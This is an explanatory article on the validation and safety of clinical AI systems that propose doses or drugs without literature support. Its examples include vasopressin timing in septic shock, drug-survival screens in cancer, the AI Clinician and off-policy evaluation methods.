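# Clinical AI that recommends doses or drugs the medical literature does not support: safety and validation

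## What an unsupported recommendation is and how a system comes to make one

Some clinical AI systems learn from the records of past patients: what condition each patient was in, which treatment followed, and how the patient fared. Such a system does not start from textbooks, so its output can depart from them. It may propose a dose outside accepted practice, or a drug for a disease that the drug was never meant to treat. An unsupported recommendation is a dose or drug that a learned system proposes although guidelines, labels and published studies give it no support, whether or not it is correct. (A chatbot that misstates a well-known dose poses a different problem, because a reference book settles the matter.)

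One example comes from septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure so low that organs begin to fail. Doctors first raise the pressure with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and many add a second, vasopressin, if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then compared its choices with those of the doctors who had treated 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients, and the system would have started it in 87%. The system would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for the doctors.

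The 2021 edition of the international sepsis guideline noted that some clinicians add vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5. The current edition, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), suggests it for patients on "escalating doses" and names no threshold. Panel members who use vasopressin start it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3, which the guideline describes as similar to the system's figure. The typical doses therefore hardly conflict, but a quarter of the system's starts came at 0.08 or below, while the middle half of the panel starts between 0.2 and 0.5. Giving the drug to nearly nine in ten patients also seems hard to reconcile with advice about patients whose norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

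The other example concerns a choice of drug. In *Discovery of Noncancer Drug Effects on Survival in Electronic Health Records*, Wu, Warner and colleagues (2019) studied 146 drugs prescribed for conditions other than cancer, using the records of 43,310 cancer patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Twenty-two of the drugs were associated with longer survival, including statins, which lower cholesterol, omeprazole, which treats heartburn, and tamsulosin, which treats an enlarged prostate. Nine of the associations, including omeprazole's, appeared again in 98,366 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Wu and colleagues offered the list as a source of hypotheses, but a system that turned it directly into advice would recommend drugs such as omeprazole to people with cancer.

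### How a dose or a use earns acceptance

A drug's dose usually comes from dose-finding studies. Investigators give small groups of people increasing doses, watch for harm, and then compare how well a few tolerable doses work. Randomised trials follow, which assign people to the drug or a comparator by chance, so that any initial differences between the groups are due to luck. If the results satisfy a regulator, it approves the drug for the conditions, doses and patients listed on the label. Guideline panels later weigh the accumulated trials and advise on when to use the drug.

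Prescott and colleagues grade that advice in two ways. They rate the certainty of the evidence from high to very low, and they call each recommendation strong (nearly every patient in the situation should get the treatment) or conditional (the right choice may vary with the patient's values and circumstances). They strongly recommend norepinephrine over dopamine as the first vasopressor, based on high-certainty evidence. Their advice to add vasopressin is conditional and draws on nine trials with 1,439 patients, in which the risk of death with vasopressin was 0.89 times the risk without it (the confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.01, just includes no effect). The panel also strongly recommends narrowing antibiotic treatment once the laboratory has identified the microbe, although the evidence for doing so is of very low certainty. A system that departs from a guideline may therefore be contradicting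 a well-tested finding or only a panel's best judgement.

Clinicians can also prescribe off-label, which means using an approved drug for a condition, dose or group that its label does not cover. This is legal in the United States and many other countries. Regulators control what a manufacturer may claim for its drug and leave most prescribing to clinical judgement. Labels also lag behind practice, since a manufacturer has little reason to pay for new trials of a drug whose patent has expired. The evidence for off-label uses ranges from good trials to very little. Methylene blue is a standard treatment for a disorder of the blood's oxygen-carrying pigment, but there is very little evidence for its off-label use as a rescue drug in septic shock. The sepsis panel found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against this use. In their own practice, 69% of the panel never or almost never give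 it, 23% sometimes do, and the few others usually or almost always do.

A reasonable argument for looking beyond clinical trials is that they often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other medicines, so guidelines based on them describe a population unlike the one in the clinic. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* (Angehrn, Haldna and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about a Dutch system that predicts which antibiotic will clear a particular patient's urinary tract infection. Some of the paper's co-authors worked for Pacmed, which developed the system. It learned from the records of more than 200,000 patients. The records include the kinds of people trials exclude, but it is harder to establish whether they contain enough to show what a treatment did for these patients.

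### Learning a dose from treatment records

Systems that propose doses commonly use reinforcement learning, a method that learns which action to take in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. The situation, or state, is the system's record of the patient at that moment. The action is the treatment, and the reward is a score for what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives the treatment to choose in each state, or the probability of choosing each treatment.

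In the vasopressin system, the state consisted of 14 measurements, updated every hour, together with fixed characteristics such as age and weight. The action was to start vasopressin or not. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, in an organ-failure score, in lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and in the norepinephrine dose. Unlike a game-playing program, which can try a bad move and learn from losing, a medical system can learn only from decisions that doctors have already made.

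A small example shows how this can produce a strange dose. *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes* treats the patient's condition as the state and the medication level as the action, and bases the reward on control of HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is +1 if HbA1c is under control at the next visit and −1 if not, and that the records include 205 patients whose HbA1c is too high.

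| What the doctors did | Patients | Reached control | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the dose | 100 | 30 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| Raised it moderately | 100 | 60 | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 |
| Doubled it | 5 | 4 | 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60 |

A method that treats these averages as accurate recommends doubling the dose for every patient in this state. That recommendation is based on five people, whom the doctors may have picked because they looked able to tolerate the doubled dose. The reward counts only HbA1c, so a dangerous fall in blood sugar would not have lowered the policy's score.

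Real systems look further ahead than one visit. They give each action a in state s a value,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where R is the expected immediate reward, T is the probability that the patient moves to state s′, and V is the value of being in that state under the best available treatment. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The vasopressin system used 0.99 per hour, so a reward one day away counted for about 79% of an immediate one, and a reward 120 hours away, the furthest the system looked, for about 30%. T can come from simple counting. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson’s disease using reinforcement learning* divides the number of times patients moved from one disease state to another on a given medication by the total number of transitions. Where the counts are small, the estimates are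 noisy, and a method that always picks the highest value tends to pick the ones that luck has inflated. Developers know about this: *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a sepsis system whose learning algorithm includes a correction for such overestimates.

The choice of reward can also produce surprising advice by itself. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the vasopressin system lost 20 points for a death and gained one point for a decrease in the norepinephrine dose. Over a stay of up to 120 hourly steps, the small gains could add up to more than the penalty for dying. Randomised trials have shown that vasopressin and related drugs reduce the need for norepinephrine-type drugs, so this reward favours starting vasopressin even if survival does not change. Kalimouttou and colleagues reran the analysis with equal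 weights on every component, but Murray and colleagues argue that this made death count for even less. They ask for a version in which the smaller rewards can never exceed the penalty for death.

### Screening drugs against outcomes

In a mass screen, analysts choose an outcome and test a long list of drugs against it, with no sequence of decisions involved. For each drug, they divide patients into those with a prescription on record and those without, adjust for recorded differences such as age and tumour stage, and compare how the two groups did. An association that passes a statistical threshold is called a drug signal, which means that nobody has yet confirmed it as an effect of the drug.

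The approach is attractive because nobody needs to suspect beforehand that a heartburn drug might matter in cancer, but this is also why its results so often have no supporting literature. The signals can suggest harm as well as benefit. According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, studies on one large records platform linked statins and the diabetes drug metformin to better survival in head and neck cancer, and ibuprofen to worse survival.

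A signal is harder to apply to a patient than a learned dosing policy, because it describes an average over many patients and doesn't specify a dose or when to start treatment. Wu and colleagues, for example, counted a single prescription as exposure. Anyone who turns such a signal into a recommendation has to get the dose and the choice of patient from another source.

### Five explanations of a surprising output

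A surprising dose or drug recommendation may reflect a real effect, chance, confounding by indication, an error in the data or their processing, or extrapolation beyond the data, and the output looks the same in every case.

Recommending vasopressin earlier could reflect a real effect if the drug helps patients most before their shock becomes severe. Some evidence from outside the records supports this. In VASST, the largest trial of adding vasopressin to norepinephrine, deaths within 28 days did not differ clearly overall (35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% without it). Among patients in less severe shock, 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. This subgroup result is weak evidence because its statistical significance is borderline, but it is consistent with the system's recommendation.

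Chance matters most when analysts make many comparisons. If they tested 146 useless drugs at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, about seven would appear to change survival. Wu and colleagues used a rule designed to keep false findings to about a tenth of those flagged, or roughly three of the 30 helpful and harmful associations they found at Vanderbilt. The rule accounts only for chance, so it does not remove a bias that affects every comparison.

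Confounding by indication is distortion that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. For instance, doctors narrow antibiotic treatment in patients who are already improving, so narrowing can look as if it saves lives. Prescott and colleagues give this warning about a pooled result in which patients whose treatment was narrowed had 0.77 times the risk of death, and 24 of the 26 underlying studies were observational. The ibuprofen signal may be confounded in the same way, since people with more advanced tumours may have more pain and take more painkillers.

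Records of vasopressin treatment can mislead in the same way. Patients who receive the drug at higher norepinephrine doses die more often, and Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes this to how sick they were rather than to the timing. If doctors hold vasopressin back for patients who are deteriorating, early treatment will look beneficial in the records whether or not it helps. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many recorded factors and found lower odds of death when treatment matched their system's advice (odds ratio 0.81). But their data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. By a calculation Murray and colleagues cite, an unrecorded factor that raised the chance of receiving vasopressin and the risk of death by 46% each could explain the whole result.

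Errors in data can be mundane. A clinician may disregard a wildly abnormal blood result as a mishandled sample, while a system takes it as the patient's true condition. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) give this example in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, along with one about missing data. Electronic records cannot capture unmeasured fluid loss, so a system may call for more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged. Processing also introduces errors. In the cancer screen, survival time started at diagnosis, while any prescription on record counted as exposure. Someone who lives longer has more time to collect a prescription for almost anything, which means that long survival could cause the exposure rather than result from it.

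Extrapolation occurs when a system makes a recommendation about a patient or dose that its records barely cover, as when a system trained on adults recommends a dose for a small child. The recommended dose is based on dissimilar cases, but it can look as precise as any other. A related danger is that some systems consider only the patient's present state. Habli and colleagues warn that this could lead the AI Clinician, a sepsis dosing system from Imperial College London, to advise sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

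These explanations can also combine. The systems in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* consistently advised vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the algorithm and the training method, so a quirk of one algorithm is unlikely to be the cause, but a problem in the records used by every version could be. For example, doctors may have withdrawn treatment from patients they judged to be dying. The records would then link the absence of vasopressors with death, and the systems would have few treated patients to learn from in those final hours.

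### When absence from the literature counts against a claim

It is tempting to treat a lack of published support as a verdict. How much it counts depends on whether anyone has looked. In terms of odds, the chance that an effect is real should change by the ratio

P(no published support | the effect is real) / P(no published support | there is no effect).

If nobody has run a trial, support will be missing whether or not the effect exists. The likelihood ratio (the probability of finding no support if the effect exists, divided by the probability if it does not) is then close to 1, so the absence of support is almost no evidence against the claim. Suppose instead that a trial had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it found nothing. The ratio is then 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and a claim that started at a 30% probability falls to about 4%.

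A system that recommended dopamine as the first vasopressor would be in the second situation, because trials have compared it with norepinephrine and the evidence is of high certainty. The norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin is much closer to the first, and Prescott and colleagues list it among the questions that need further study. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that an earlier trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, below the system's 0.20. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, compares hospitals that aim to add vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose equivalent to 0.1 of norepinephrine with hospitals that wait until 0.4. Both thresholds fall within current American practice, so a clinician who rejects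 a start at 0.20 only because no trial has endorsed that figure is applying a standard that usual practice does not meet either.

A lack of published studies leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, and for a new use of a drug that probability is usually low. Wu and colleagues put the success rate of drug development in general below 8%. They also mention that researchers tend to publish positive results and leave negative ones unpublished. For an old and widely used drug, then, a lack of published studies may mean that nobody tested the idea, or that somebody tested it, found no effect and never published the result.

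## What past records can say about a dose that was rarely given

Developers usually test a dosing system on old records before anyone follows its advice. They look for past patients whose doctors happened to give the treatment the system would have recommended, and use those patients' outcomes to estimate how well its advice would work. This method, called off-policy evaluation, works best when the system's recommendations are similar to what the doctors did, so it is less reliable for a dose that few doctors have ever given.

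### Reweighting past patients

A common technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment would be more likely under the new policy than it was under their doctors. Analysts first estimate the probability that doctors would choose each treatment for a patient in a given state. The records show only the treatment each patient received, so analysts have to estimate these probabilities from similar patients. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, find the most similar recorded states and check which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses the doctors chose in them.

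Each patient then gets a weight, which is a product over all time steps t:

w = ∏ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_doctors(a_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the patient's state at step t and a_t is the treatment on record. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state. If doctors gave that dose half the time, a patient who received it counts double, because they also stand in for a similar patient who did not. Three such steps give a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If every doctor already does what the policy recommends, the ratio is 1. If the doctor did something else at even one step, the weight is 0 and the patient drops out of the calculation.

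The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns,

V = Σ wG / Σ w,

where the return G is the total reward over a patient's stay, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Four invented patients show how the two formulas behave.

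| Patient | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +100 | +800 |
| B | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| C | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| D | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | +600 |

The estimate is 600/10 = +60, which corresponds to 80% survival, although only one of the four patients lived. The effective sample size is 10²/(64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5. The result depends so heavily on patient A that the estimate would have been −100 if A had died.

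An older version of the estimator divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Here it would give 600/4 = +150, which is higher than if every patient had survived. Its estimates are right on average over many samples, but any one of them can be far off. When Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried it on sepsis records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, the estimates fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted average always stays within that range but has some bias. Gottesman and colleagues distrust it too because the older version's estimates vary so widely and both versions depend on the same few patients.

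### How the matching patients run out

A patient's recorded treatment has to match the new policy at every step, so even modest disagreement soon excludes almost all patients. Suppose that doctors match a fixed recommendation 80% of the time at each of 18 four-hour steps, which cover three days of treatment. If agreement at each step is independent of the others, the share of patients who match throughout is 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, which is about 180 patients in a database of 10,000. With 90% agreement the share is 15%, and with 50% it is about four in a million.

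In real records the loss can be worse. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that, on average, only 25 had a weight above zero. They then tried a policy that always picks the doctors' most common action, which is as close to ordinary practice as a fixed rule can get, and it matched only 167. (They counted every patient with a non-zero weight. The formula above can never give a higher number, and it gives a lower one when the weights are uneven.)

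The patients who remain are also unusual. The 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for treatment to differ from the policy. In the same experiments, one estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. Only patients who received neither treatment match that policy, and most of them were never very ill. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), by the system's developers, gives the same explanation for the no-drug policy's high score. The paper denies that this effect inflates the AI Clinician's own score, since the system on average gives more vasopressor than doctors do. That answers the objection that the evaluation favours untreated patients,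 but the patients who match a policy of heavy treatment can also be unrepresentative.

Like long stays, rarely chosen treatments can shrink the effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a single-author preprint from the South Korean company JLK, evaluated a policy for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke. The data covered 44,894 patients and only two decision steps, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or fewer than 100 patients. Rhee attributes this to treatments that doctors seldom chose, such as an anticoagulant without a statin, which 2.5% of patients received.

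In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 500 patients and got an even smaller effective sample size, 1.9. One patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight. A policy they trained only to imitate doctors reached just 2, probably because the imitation and the separate estimate of the doctors' habits differed slightly at each step and the differences multiplied over the stay.

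The vasopressin system from the previous section has the same problem. It would have started the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors did so in 31%, so treatment differed from its advice in at least 56% of the records. Counting differences in the hour the drug was started could raise that share.

### Filling the gaps with a model

Analysts do not need complete matches if they model what would have happened under the new policy. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the value Q(s, a) of giving treatment a to a patient in state s, assuming the new policy makes every later decision. It works backwards from the outcome, fitting each value to the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state. This lets analysts combine one patient's first day with another patient's second day. But when doctors rarely gave a dose, its fitted value is extrapolated from other doses or other patients.

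A poor model can greatly overestimate how well a policy would work. In the experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, a policy under which nobody died would have been worth about 50 points, because later rewards counted for less. The model valued the learned policy at about 70, as if every patient would survive and also leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. Taking the value directly from the system that chose the treatments is riskier still, because the system tends to recommend actions that it overrates. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that such values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation.

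Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use the weighted patients to correct its errors. This usually makes the estimate steadier, but the correction still depends on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out. Pei and colleagues used an estimator of this kind, but so few patients contributed to the correction that much of the support for their result has to come from the model's prediction.

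Some studies plot mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. A policy appears right if mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, but poor policies can produce the same pattern. Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar U-shaped curves for their learned policy, a policy that picked doses at random, and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny on the scale of the plot, so the patients with large gaps were mostly those who were very sick.

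### Three assumptions at the bedside

Even with a large effective sample size, the estimate depends on three assumptions: overlap (similar patients sometimes received the recommended treatment), no unmeasured confounding (the data include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome), and correctly recorded states (patients the system treats as alike are alike in the ways that matter).

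Overlap tends to fail for the sickest patients, since hardly any doctor would withhold treatment from them. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained often recommended minimal treatment for people with the worst organ-failure scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated an almost untried alternative more highly. Reweighting cannot expose this mistake if the records contain no untreated patients. If they contain a few, the weights depend on how often doctors make that rare choice, which a handful of cases cannot establish precisely. When a patient received the recommended dose, the patient's weight is multiplied by 100 if doctors choose that dose 1% of the time, but by only 50 if they choose it 2% of the time.

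Unmeasured confounding arises whenever doctors act on something that the database doesn't record. Critics of the AI Clinician published the record of a patient whose blood pressure stayed at 50, below the usual target of 65, for more than ten hours while the vasopressor dose hardly changed. Komorowski and colleagues replied that circumstances outside the record probably explained this. That seems likely, but an algorithm learning from such records would attribute the outcome to the dose. No statistical test can establish that a dataset contains every confounder, so people who know the disease and how their colleagues treat it must judge whether it does.

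The assumption about states can fail even when every recorded number is correct. In an invented example, the record shows only that each patient has a blood pressure of 60. Half of the patients have falling pressure, and doctors give 90% of them a vasopressor. The other half have steady pressure, and 10% of them get the drug. Among treated patients, 40% die in the falling group and 10% in the steady group. If everyone received the drug, 25% would die. But 37% of the treated patients on record die, because most of them come from the falling group. Adding more patients of the same kind would make the 37% estimate more precise but no closer to 25%.

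Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version of this for single decisions. A policy's value can be recovered for certain only if patients who share a record have the same importance weight for each treatment. In the example, a policy of always giving the drug has a weight of 1/0.9 (about 1.1) for falling pressure and 1/0.1 = 10 for steady pressure, so the condition fails.

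Developers of sepsis systems often sort patients into a few hundred groups, which puts many dissimilar patients in the same group. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

Raw hospital data also contain simpler errors. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in one database, and many hospitals had not stored the actual rates of their infusion pumps. The team excluded hospitals with doubtful data, which protects the analysis but narrows the set of patients it covers. Dividing time into four-hour blocks can also make it unclear whether a treatment came before or after a change in the patient.

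Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which suggests three questions to ask about any such study. Did the system have all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients did the evaluation really use? Will the system behave as intended with new patients? The last question covers failures that even perfect reweighting would miss, such as a badly chosen reward. A policy that suits one hospital may also fail at another, or at the same hospital a year later if treatment standards change.

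### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Since nobody can rule out an unrecorded reason for treatment, analysts often ask how strong it would have to be to account for the result. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, answers this with one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain away an association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

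E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, one inverts it first.

The formula follows from a limit on how much a hidden factor can change the observed risk ratio. If the factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by up to p, and is up to q times as common in one treatment group as in the other, it can change the ratio by a factor of at most pq/(p + q − 1). For example, a factor that quadruples the risk and is twice as common in one group could change the ratio by a factor of up to 8/5 = 1.6. The E-value is the smallest number that, used for both p and q, would be enough to produce the whole association.

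In an example from VanderWeele and Ding, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed infants. The E-value is about 7.3 for this estimate and 3.0 for its lower confidence limit of 1.8, so a hidden factor would need to be fairly strongly associated with both feeding method and death even to make the result compatible with no effect.

The vasopressin result is much more fragile. Its odds ratio was 0.81, which inverts to 1.23. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when the outcome is common, as death is in septic shock, so *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root when the outcome affects 15% of patients or more. The square root is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or about 1.46. The 46% that Murray and colleagues cite comes from this value, and a delay in controlling the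 infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

A high E-value offers less protection than it may seem to, because it does not cover measurement error, missing data or bias in which patients enter the analysis. It also treats unmeasured confounders as if they had one combined strength, and several modest confounders can add up to a strong one. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, warn that even a large E-value may be weak evidence when there are multiple unmeasured confounders, and they decline to set a cut-off for what counts as large. Balancing the groups on measured factors can also leave them less balanced on unmeasured ones, as happened in the simulations in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*.

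In Rhee's stroke study, one version of the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors, with a high E-value of 18.37, but the result did not last. The policy's reward relied mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start. Rhee replaced that outcome with the difference between each patient's actual disability and the level a model predicted from their condition at admission. After a similar correction to the penalty for early deterioration, the estimated gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which is compatible with no gain.

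The figure of 18.37 should be discounted somewhat because Rhee divided the gain by its standard error, which is not the usual method. A tiny but precisely estimated gain can score very highly that way, and even the original gain was only about 6% of one point on the seven-level disability scale. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. The result is still a warning about the reward, because a check for hidden causes of treatment did not detect that the outcome measure largely tracked severity.

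### Staying close to what doctors do

Developers can design a system to rarely propose actions that the records cannot evaluate. This restriction is useful because a system that cannot experiment gets no feedback when it overrates an action. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, explains that the error then spreads to every earlier state from which the action seems reachable.

The simplest precaution is to restrict which treatments the AI can recommend. Sun and Tang exclude any treatment whose estimated probability among doctors falls below a threshold. The AI Clinician also excludes treatments that doctors seldom gave. Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors chose its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of 750 patient states, which leaves 237 states where they chose it 5% of the time or less. Each time a doctor's choice matches the AI's in one of those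 237 states, the patient's weight in the evaluation is multiplied by at least 20, so even with the restriction, the evaluation can still depend on too few patients.

Pessimistic methods keep all the actions but lower the estimated value of those with little data. A well-known version, conservative Q-learning, lowers the values of unfamiliar actions during training. Wanjari's variant measures how far a combination of state and treatment lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the records, and subtracts a penalty that grows with that distance. Its sepsis results mostly measure agreement with doctors, which is some evidence of caution but not evidence that patients would do better.

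In the diabetes example from the previous section, suppose developers subtract a penalty of c/√n from the average reward of each action, where n is the number of patients who received that action and c sets the degree of caution.

| Action | Patients | Average reward | After penalty, c = 1 | After penalty, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the dose | 100 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Raised it moderately | 100 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
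| Doubled it | 5 | +0.60 | +0.15 | −0.29 |

With c = 1 the system still recommends doubling the dose, and with c = 2 it recommends the moderate increase. The extra caution prevents a mistake if the five patients did well by luck, but it keeps us from discovering a better dose if doubling really does help. We can't tell from five patients which is true, so the choice of c is partly a judgement about which error would be worse.

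A third approach is to blend the learned policy with the doctors' own. Sun and Tang evaluate a policy that follows the system's choice with 90% probability and otherwise samples from the doctors' choices. Each decision where the doctor disagreed with the system then multiplies the patient's weight by 0.1 instead of 0, so fewer patients drop out of the calculation. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues moved their policy towards the doctors' until the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of patients used for the adjustment, with a minimum of ten. The resulting estimate is more stable, but it applies to the blended policy and doesn't show how patients would fare if a clinician always followed the original recommendation.

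Pei and colleagues describe a conflict between two ways of learning from records. Imitating doctors ignores outcomes and can only reproduce current practice, while maximising estimated value pushes a system towards the treatments that are hardest to verify from the records. Safer policies can therefore discover less. In their guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues accept this and conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. This makes the method weakest for unsupported doses, where its answer would be most useful.

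### When doctors differ for no good reason

Records may still be enough to rank the treatments that doctors already use. Two equally sick patients sometimes receive different doses only because they had different doctors, one of whom trained in a hospital that favours early vasopressin. The choice of dose then has nothing to do with the patient's prospects, so the comparison resembles a small randomised trial. Both doses are also common, so there is enough overlap to compare them. Gottesman and colleagues defend a modest use of records along these lines, in which an algorithm could identify the best of the decisions that doctors actually made and help others to copy them. They argue that dismissing the data altogether would be like telling a clinician to learn only from personal experience. Komorowski and colleagues have a similar aim for sepsis, where practice varies widely and trials have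 left many questions about dosing unanswered.

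## Dosing systems tested on hospital records

The best-known attempt to learn doses from hospital records is the AI Clinician, the sepsis system mentioned earlier, which advises on intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues published it in 2018 and reported that, by March 2019, well over a dozen preprints had used their sepsis dataset.

### How the AI Clinician chose its doses

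The developers trained the system on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital, from the public database MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, from a database that the manufacturer Philips maintains. They described each patient with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier treatment, in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 states. The system could choose no dose or one of four dose ranges for fluids, and likewise for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.

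The policy gained 100 points for each patient alive after 90 days and lost 100 for each death. The Philips data had no 90-day follow-up, so that test used death in hospital. The developers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination of doses, then used a standard algorithm to find the combination with the highest expected return in each state. They repeated this with 500 different groupings of patients and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit when tested on Boston patients they had held back. Luck probably helped the best of 500 candidates score well on those patients, so the Philips result is more informative than the Boston one.

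In the Philips data, the estimated value of the system's policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The system would have given vasopressors more often than the doctors did (30% of the time versus 17%) and would have given less fluid.

A value of 84.5 implies a very large benefit. The system discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a survivor with a full 72 hours of records scores only about 84 points (100 × 0.99¹⁷). Almost all the patients who carried weight in the estimate must therefore have survived, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the test data died in hospital. Even without discounting, 84.5 would correspond to about 92% survival. The developers noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. Adjusting two existing treatments seems unlikely to more than halve mortality, and it seems more likely that the weighted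 patients were unusually healthy.

The result also depended on how the analysts estimated the doctors' habits. When the developers kept the system's policy fixed and estimated those habits from 500 different groupings, the system's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of cases. The system also had a small unfair advantage because it could use some laboratory results before the doctors would have received them.

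The developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Doctors' vasopressor doses were within 10% or 0.02 micrograms per kilogram per minute of the recommendation (whichever was smaller) 58% of the time. But most of this agreement was on giving no vasopressor. Doctors gave none 83% of the time and the system would have given none 70% of the time, so both chose none at least 53% of the time (83 + 70 − 100). The system recommended a vasopressor 30% of the time, but it and the doctors agreed on a dose above zero at most 5% of the time. The test data therefore included few patients who received the vasopressor doses that the system would have added.

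### The exchange with Jeter and colleagues

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system's evaluation was unsound and that its advice could harm patients. The developers published a reply in March.

Jeter and colleagues first pointed out that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. The developers answered that only the healthiest patients match such a policy, which explains the score. Jeter and colleagues also had a broader complaint. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it barely counts in the system's score if the system would have treated the patient differently. The developers replied, correctly, that little can be inferred when the two policies differ,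 whichever is right. The evaluation therefore cannot support the system's advice for the patients about whom it disagrees with doctors most.

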